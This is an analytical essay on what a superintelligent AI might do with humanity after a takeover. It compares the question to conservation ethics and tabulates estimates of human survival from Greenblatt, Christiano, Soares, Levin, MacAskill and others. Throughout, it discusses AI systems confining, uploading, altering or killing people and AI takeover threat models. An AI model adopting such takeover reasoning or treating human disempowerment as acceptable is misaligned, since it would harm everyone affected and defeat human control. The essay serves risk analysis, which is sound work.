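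Gary Comstock, in *Two Views of Animals in Environmental Ethics* (2017), points out that both camps value individuals and wholes but disagree about which gives the other its value. He sides with those who start from individuals. On their view, an ecosystem matters because the animals in it need it to live well.

If an AI valued only the human species, a person's protection would depend on how many other people there were. Any one death among eight billion would hardly matter, but each of the last fifty people would be very valuable. If the AI valued individuals, as Regan did, the size of the population would not affect anyone's claim to protection. The AI would then also have a reason to look after Earth, because the people living there need it.

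### How few people the species needs

Geneticists have rules of thumb for how small a population can safely be. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of British otters, describes the "50/500 rule". An effective population of 50 is enough to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and one of 500 keeps enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. Some researchers want to double both numbers. American Scientist's *A Magic Number?* reports on an Australian team that proposed about 5,000 adults for any species, enough for it to last the one to ten million years that species usually do. Other ecologists doubt that one number suits every species.

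Estimates for humans come mostly from people who study starships and want to know how small a crew could travel for centuries and still found a healthy colony. *HERITAGE* (2017) cites two early answers. The anthropologist John Moore calculated that 150–180 people would be enough for a 200-year journey. Cameron Smith, another anthropologist, recommended 14,000–44,000, so that the crew's descendants would be healthy after five generations even if a disaster struck on the way.

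The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin then simulated a crew of 150, which became inbred and shrank by two-thirds in 200 years. But in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), Marin and C. Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year journey with stricter rules. The program prevented relatives from having children together, let women have three children on average while there was room, and stopped new pregnancies once the ship was full. Starting with 25 couples, about half of the missions arrived with a healthy crew. With 34 couples, at least 94% did, and with 49 couples, or 98 people, all did.

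Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit, because their program leaves out mutation and genetic drift, the random loss of diversity that also affects zoo animals. The formula for zoo populations gives a rough estimate of the loss from drift. Over a journey of 6,300 years, or about 250 human generations, a population with an effective size of 98 would lose 72% of its genetic diversity, and one with an effective size of 500, the most the ship could carry, would lose 22%.

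*World ships* (2020) reviews these estimates and suggests starting with about 1,000 people in a self-sufficient village, which designers could duplicate for a larger crew. Early farming villages around the world averaged about 1,100 people, although they exchanged marriage partners with their neighbours. In Live Science's *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*, Smith said nobody should aim for the bare minimum, comparing it to flying with exactly enough fuel to reach the runway.

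| Source of estimate | People | Share of eight billion | What the number is meant to ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 1 in 82 million | A healthy crew after 6,300 years of controlled breeding |
| Moore | 150–180 | About 1 in 50 million | Survival for 200 years |
| *World ships* | 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | A less precarious start |
| Australian team | 5,000 adults | 1 in 1.6 million | A normal lifespan for any species |
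| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 1 in 570,000 to 1 in 180,000 | Health after five generations and a disaster |

A superintelligence could probably manage with the smaller numbers. Smith wants a large crew mainly because a ship's passengers have nowhere to go if something goes wrong, but an AI could prevent many disasters or keep frozen eggs and sperm in reserve. Even if the species needed as many survivors as Smith's largest crew, more than 99.999% of people could die without endangering it. Conservationists sometimes accept far fewer survivors. They count the vaquita as a prevented extinction, with six known to be alive.

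Saving the species can also conflict with people's control over their lives. The smallest estimate, 98 people, is enough only if someone decides who may have children, with whom and when, for longer than recorded history.

### How much the method matters to the rescuers

Pannell and his colleagues surveyed Australians about how they wanted 12 threatened animals to be conserved and what they would pay for it. Most respondents favoured keeping the animals in zoos and killing feral animals that ate or competed with them. They were less keen on measures to reduce inbreeding. The method affected what they would pay for most of the species, but according to Pannell Discussions, the team concluded that "how extinction is prevented is much less important than that it is avoided."

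Those respondents were judging on behalf of animals that had no say, and a numbat might care a good deal whether it lived in a forest or a cage. If an AI felt about humans as these Australians felt about numbats, it would be fairly content to keep humans in a zoo, even though the people inside would think the method of preservation was the main issue.

### What people would keep in each case

People who debate AI takeover have suggested several conditions in which humans might survive.

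| Outcome | Species | People now alive | Bodies | Societies | Control over the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Yes | Those the AI lets in | Yes | Possibly | Within limits the AI sets |
| Shelter on a ruined Earth | Yes | Those the AI shelters | Yes | Mostly lost | Very little |
| Uploads | Disputed | Disputed | No | Possibly | Depends on who runs the computers |
| Stored brain scans | No | Disputed, and inactive | No | No | None |
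| Altered humans | Disputed | Possibly | Changed | Probably changed | None, if the AI chooses the changes |

A reserve could range from a fenced valley to the whole Earth. If it were the whole Earth and the AI otherwise left people alone, they would keep nearly everything they have now but lose the chance to expand beyond Earth. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe confining humanity to "a terrarium" as a waste of a universe that people could have filled with love and laughter.

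Philosophers have noticed a similar problem with wilderness. People value it partly because it is outside their control, but keeping it that way can require constant management. Thomas Birch argued in 1990 that this amounts to imprisoning wild places, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Humans in a similar reserve would know that a superintelligence had confined them, whereas deer may not notice a fence they never reach.

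A reserve could also preserve societies too rigidly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. That might preserve the culture of the 2020s very well, but today's societies exist because earlier ones were free to change, and most people would not want their ancestors' values enforced on them forever.

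People in a shelter would still have their bodies and one another, but they would depend entirely on the AI, and most of what they had built would be gone. Some people want such refuges anyway, as a precaution against other catastrophes. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Live Science that an isolated refuge could let some of humanity carry on, and compared it to the Svalbard seed vault. People who plan refuges treat their own species much as conservationists treat others. They would save everyone if they could, but they think saving a few is much better than saving nobody.

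Whether uploads would preserve the people now alive depends on whether a working copy of someone's brain is that person. Conservationists don't have to answer this question about a cloned ferret, because it is a member of its species whether or not it is the same ferret as the original. Soares finds that most people he meets doubt that an upload of them would be them. Even people who accept uploading might dislike the result. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that puts everyone's digitised brains into a simulated world and doesn't intervene, and the first people to master the simulation rule the others until the stars burn out. Humans would still control their future in that case, but only a few people would hold that control.

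An AI might preserve people only as stored brain scans, which do nothing until someone runs them. Soares thinks most people would count it as death if an AI destroyed their bodies but kept a backup, even if it later ran the backup in a simulation or an alien zoo. But he came to think it might be misleading to predict everyone's death without mentioning this possibility, and considered adding footnotes about it. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Christiano thought the distinction between killing people and storing them was important if an AI would devote only a trillionth of its resources to kindness. If it would devote a billionth, he didn't think anyone would have to die.

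Altered humans are the hardest case to judge. *Humor?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, led to a discussion of what would happen if aliens bred people into something that resembled us as a pug resembles a wolf. One participant guessed that dogs and cats are happier than their wild ancestors, since they live longer, eat better and needn't fear attack at night. That may be true, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks only happiness matters. But wolves still exist alongside pugs, whereas if an AI altered everyone, no people like us would remain.

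People also change through education, medicine and growing older, and usually don't think of this as dying out. A change seems much more like destruction when someone else chooses it. Control over the future therefore affects how much the other four things are worth. People who had that control could decide for themselves whether to become uploads or live under old laws. Without it, they might lose their bodies or societies whenever the AI changed its mind.

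### Help that ends badly

Soares and Christiano argued about whether a slightly kind AI would leave people this sort of control. Soares agreed that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying existing people's preferences in exactly the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought most of the many ways to "satisfy" a weak agent's preferences would end badly.

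For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people might wish for things that left them alive and well. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, which don't settle whether the AI should let the baby grow up. Soares would want the AI to follow people's extrapolated volition, meaning roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He expected a superintelligence could work this out. But it might care instead about what people said they wanted, or what their behaviour suggested they wanted, and it would have no reason to regard this as a mistake.

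He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. They would mean well but would be reshaping the aliens to suit human values. If so, humans are not an example of a powerful species that helps weaker beings get what they want, and Christiano's argument has no other observed example.

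Christiano thought this made kindness sound much more fragile than it is, since ordinary helpers change their plans when a creature hates what they propose. He imagined a weaker species that could speak clearly and was waiting for humans to arrive. Some of its members hope that humans, who would gain almost nothing by killing them, will let them live their lives using a trillionth of the universe. Others are sure that humans will have strong opinions about their society and will transform it in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the second prediction implausible.

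He thinks respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and that a helper can do that without a perfect theory of what the person would want after ideal reflection. For example, a guest can know that she shouldn't burn down her host's house without understanding the host's deepest values.

Soares answered that he was more worried about people approving each step and still arriving somewhere they would have rejected at the beginning than about help they would hate from the start. This could happen because people's preferences are not very consistent. Teenagers, for example, often hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit themselves to one permanently if they had the power to. He thought that even humans who sincerely tried to help aliens would find it hard to give them power and wisdom in the right order.

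Christiano's argument about immediate disasters is the stronger one, because a helper that pays any attention to objections will not kill people who are begging it to stop. His reply is weaker against gradual changes, because people who accept each step never object. History also suggests that well-meaning helpers can ignore objections for a long time. Governments in Australia and Canada took Indigenous children from their families for generations, often saying it was for the children's good, although the families plainly hated it. Both governments eventually apologised, which supports Christiano's view that people notice, but by then they had done a great deal of damage.

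### Leaving people alone

Another participant in the discussion, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the simplest form of kindness is not to intervene. An AI would give people some resources and let them run their own affairs. The difficult part would be deciding which outside influences were acceptable. He thought that talk of satisfying preferences leads a helper to intervene too much.

Regan recommended a similar general policy for wild animals, which *Tom Regan on Wild Animals* (2012) quotes as "let them be!" He saw that this would require interfering more with humans, such as by stopping them from destroying habitat and punishing poachers more severely. An AI that wanted to let humans be would likewise have to restrain its own industry, and perhaps other AIs.

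Nesov acknowledged that people left entirely to themselves can still come to harm, since humans themselves created the danger from AI. An AI might also hesitate to leave humans alone because they might build a rival to it. It could forbid them to make advanced computers and otherwise leave them free. Humans would suffer a real loss of control, but a much smaller one than if they lived in a zoo, and many might accept it.

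### Kept and changed, or killed

Soares began the exchange expecting that an AI's version of caring about weak agents would probably be so unlike the human version that people would end up dead. He became more open to the idea that it would keep people and warp them, but he still didn't think it was likely to do right by them in any way they would recognise. He added that an AI might confine people and give them power within those limits before they had the wisdom to use it.

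The shift was small, and Soares wasn't sure where he would end up. He and Yudkowsky write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone. They compare the remaining chance to the chance that someone who drinks poison is saved by a brilliant doctor but left paralysed from the neck down.

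The record of conservation can't settle whether Soares or Christiano is right about unwelcome help, because hardly any rescued animal can object in a way its rescuers understand. Zookeepers have to infer what a condor wants from its health and behaviour. Humans could tell an AI that they would rather live in a crowded city than a spacious reserve, or rather die than become uploads, and different people could make different choices. An AI with even a slight concern for their wishes could avoid many mistakes by asking, and honouring most of the answers would take a tiny share of its resources. The answers would make no difference to an AI that cared only about having humans around, just as it made no difference to Pannell's respondents whether numbats liked zoos.

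## Estimates of survival after an AI takeover

Several people who take the argument from conservation seriously have given numerical estimates of what would happen to humans after an AI takeover. All of these estimates are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him saying that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". The calculations are still worth checking because they show which assumptions lead to hopeful or grim answers.

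### Greenblatt's calculation

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the most detailed estimate. He starts with the danger that the AIs' industry kills people as a side effect. He thinks AIs that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. If they had it, he sees about a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

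Greenblatt also gives a 30% chance that the AIs have a large motivation, which would probably save people even where a small one failed. If it always did, the 20% chance of failure would fall to about 13%. He lowers it to 15%, which raises the chance that people are safe from industrial expansion to 72%. He then raises that chance slightly because some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. This last figure matches the chance that the AIs have no motivation to keep humans alive, although he doesn't say he derived it this way.

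Greenblatt then adds the two dangers that an AI's slight concern for humans would do little to prevent. The AI might kill people for the sake of power, or it might actively want to kill or alter them.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| Wishes to kill or alter people | 4% | About 7% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% |
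| All three combined | About 25% | About 50% |

Greenblatt gives all these figures except the 7%. He estimates an 8% chance that an AI's active wishes lead it to kill many people, and half of that 8% is extinction. The 7% comes from assuming that about 70% of people die in the other half.

To combine these shares, we multiply the chances of surviving each danger, because adding the chances of death would count some deaths twice. For the average person, that gives 0.70 × 0.93 × 0.75 = 49%, so about half of people die. For the species, it gives 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 78%, which implies a 22% chance of extinction. Greenblatt's 25% is slightly high, but the difference is trivial for numbers this rough.

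If Greenblatt's other guesses are right, a slight concern for humans would not make a takeover safe. Even if AIs were certain to have this concern, and it always stopped their industry from killing people, the same method implies that the other two dangers would kill about 30% of people on average and leave a 9% chance of extinction.

Part of the 85% comes from other parties, such as aliens, who might reward an AI for keeping humans alive. In later comments, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he had given a chance of over 50% that an AI would be slightly kind, so this guess is not very stable.

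The argument from conservation concerns only the AIs' own motives. If we replace 85% with 35% and keep Greenblatt's other numbers, the chance of extinction rises to about two-thirds, and about 80% of people die on average. His relative optimism therefore depends heavily on outside parties, and how humans treat pandas and condors is no evidence of what those parties would do.

He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%. If his other estimates stayed the same, about 55% of people would die on average.

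### Other people's numbers

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. The commenter attributed about 1% to care that came from training and most of the rest to trade with aliens. In Greenblatt's calculation, this estimate would make extinction at least 85% likely. The two agree on most of the argument's structure but reach almost opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely the AI is to care at least a little.

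Paul Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Like Greenblatt's, his estimate includes deaths from causes other than indifference, such as fighting during the takeover or AIs with spiteful wishes. Nate Soares tentatively puts the chance that people end up dead at 90%, setting aside the possibility that aliens might buy copies of them.

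In 2026, John Clark Levin argued that an AI takeover is unlikely to have a middling death toll. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, he wrote, so either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He compared this to fatal airliner accidents, of which roughly half kill everyone on board and only a few kill around 35% or 50% of the passengers.

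The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers are all in the same crash, while eight billion people are spread across the planet. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear war would kill well under half of humanity. Levin's point about resistance is better, at least for an AI that people could still hurt. An AI that people could no longer hurt could ignore their resistance or move people into shelters.

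Levin gave a 29% chance that humans die out or that a tiny fraction survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance of a death toll between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance of a lower one. These figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expected about 89% of people to die. We can reproduce that number by assuming that half of people die in the middle cases and that every takeover kills more than 1% of people:

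(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 89%

If Levin calculated it this way, almost everyone lives only in futures where no AI takes over. He would then be giving no weight to the outcome the argument from conservation predicts, a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive.

The philosopher William MacAskill is much more hopeful. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) asked why people who care about the very long-run future now worry less about extinction. MacAskill replied that if AI disempowered humanity, humans would more likely than not survive past 2100, and that he might put the chance at 80% or more. He thought humans would survive if even a tiny fraction of AIs cared slightly about them, and that killing everyone on purpose would be wasteful.

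In the same discussion, the commenter Linch found a death rate of about 35% implausible and thought that under 5% or over 95% was more likely. This conflicts with Greenblatt's view less than it seems to, because Greenblatt's 35% is the average he expects across the cases where humanity avoids extinction. A one-in-three chance that nearly everyone dies and a two-in-three chance that hardly anyone does would give about the same average.

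### The chance of a takeover

All these estimates assume that AI has already taken over or disempowered humanity, but the figures reported in newspapers usually do not. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Because his figure does not assume a takeover, comparing it with Greenblatt's 25% could wrongly suggest that Hubinger was more optimistic.

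To compare these estimates, we need the probability of a takeover. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts it at about 35% over the next ten years and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Combined with Greenblatt's estimates, this implies about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction (0.35 × 0.25), which is close to Hubinger's figure. It also implies that the average person has about an 18% chance of dying because of a takeover (0.35 × 0.5). Greenblatt expects most of the deaths to come within a few years of a takeover, but he thinks complete extinction could take much longer.

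In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano, writing mainly about permanent loss of control, estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If he still thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of killing billions, the chance of a takeover within three years that kills billions is about 7–8%, though he did not combine the two figures.

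| Person | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction, half of people dead on average | AI takeover |
| Christiano, 2023 | About 50% chance that billions die | AI takeover |
| Soares | Perhaps 90% confident that people end up dead | Misaligned superintelligence |
| Levin | 89% of people dead on average | AI takeover |
| MacAskill | Over 50%, maybe 80% or more, that the species survives past 2100 | AI disempowers humanity |
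| Hubinger | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | Nothing |
| Christiano, 2026 | 15% risk over three years, mainly of losing control | Nothing |

### What each person counts as death

Some of these people disagree less than it appears from their numbers. If an AI kept 10,000 people in a reserve and everyone else died, MacAskill would count this as survival of the species, and Levin would group it with extinction. Greenblatt would count 99.9999% of people as dead but would not call it extinction. All three could expect this outcome and still report very different probabilities.

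Greenblatt counts some people as dead even though their bodies are alive, such as someone whose brain an AI has rewired without consent so that they adore the AI. So when Soares became more open to the idea that an AI would keep people and warp them, he moved towards an outcome that Greenblatt already counts as death.

Greenblatt defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover. If the takeover caused humanity to die out in 2200, that would count as extinction under his definition but as survival under MacAskill's. Greenblatt does not count uploading as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it after reflection.

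One of Greenblatt's critics thought that an AI that cared slightly about humans would probably upload people by scanning them and discarding their bodies, since scans are easy to store and could interest more kinds of buyers. The critic added that most people might come to accept this after a month's thought, but with their present beliefs would call it something closer to death. Greenblatt replied that keeping bodies alive would take only slightly more resources, and that an AI that cared about people's wishes would avoid uploading them against their will.

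Greenblatt said that counting every upload made without informed consent as a death would not change his numbers much. Yet he later said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction caused much of the change in his views. Another commenter argued that an upload that nobody runs is effectively dead. Greenblatt agreed that this would be true if nobody ever ran it, but he expected an AI with any motive to run uploads to do so, because it would take so little energy.

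One commenter pointed out that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. These people can learn little about what they have to fear from a probability of survival that includes such outcomes.

### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about these numbers should change few decisions. He writes that people with typical views should probably act the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. Even without extinction, he expects that humans would lose power and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano and Soares also expect survivors to lose control of the future, and MacAskill says that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one.

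Christiano guessed that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of dying. He thought this difference mattered much less than whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. Another participant compared the risk to a flood, saying that someone who learns their house has a 30% chance of flooding this week will take much the same precautions as someone who learns the chance is 80%.

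But the numbers could matter to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. If the chance of a takeover is 35%, as Shlegeris estimates, a person's risk of being killed by one is about 18% if takeovers kill half of people on average, and 32% if they kill 90%. One participant observed that people might go on dying of old age if AI were halted indefinitely. A sick or elderly person who hoped that AI would find a cure might accept a risk of 18% but not 32%. For most healthy people, either risk would be a strong reason to slow down, so Greenblatt is right about most decisions.

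### What to tell the public

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman objected to telling people that they would almost certainly die. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be deceptive to tell them death is nearly certain without believing it, even if the speaker's main worry was real. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

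Soares answered that his essay was only about an AI wholly indifferent to humans, and he added a sentence at the top to make this clear. He denied misleading anyone, but agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that it will be confined to the Solar System. He also said that in half-hour talks he usually tries only to convince people that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years is above 5%.

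One participant worried that Christiano's "50%" could make the other half of outcomes sound like a small utopia, in which a slightly kind AI lets people live long and happy lives. The participant suggested that "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care" might be an acceptable simplification, since the full truth is too complicated for most audiences. Christiano replied that he objected to the simple message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He had also never meant that all survivors would be treated well.

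Christiano is right that a false simplification is a poor choice, especially when a true one is available. It takes no longer to tell people that they could permanently lose control of the world and that many or all of them could die. That message also doesn't require deciding whether uploads count as people.

This question became much more public in September 2026. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger backed him, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Many readers took this for a blunder or a marketing ploy, although prominent researchers had given similar odds for years. Scribner notes that "doom" means extinction to some, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control to others.

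Christiano's statement that week was more careful. He expected humans to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and added that "if that happens then most people could die". News coverage did not always distinguish between most people dying and human extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes this statement but refers to extinction in its headline.
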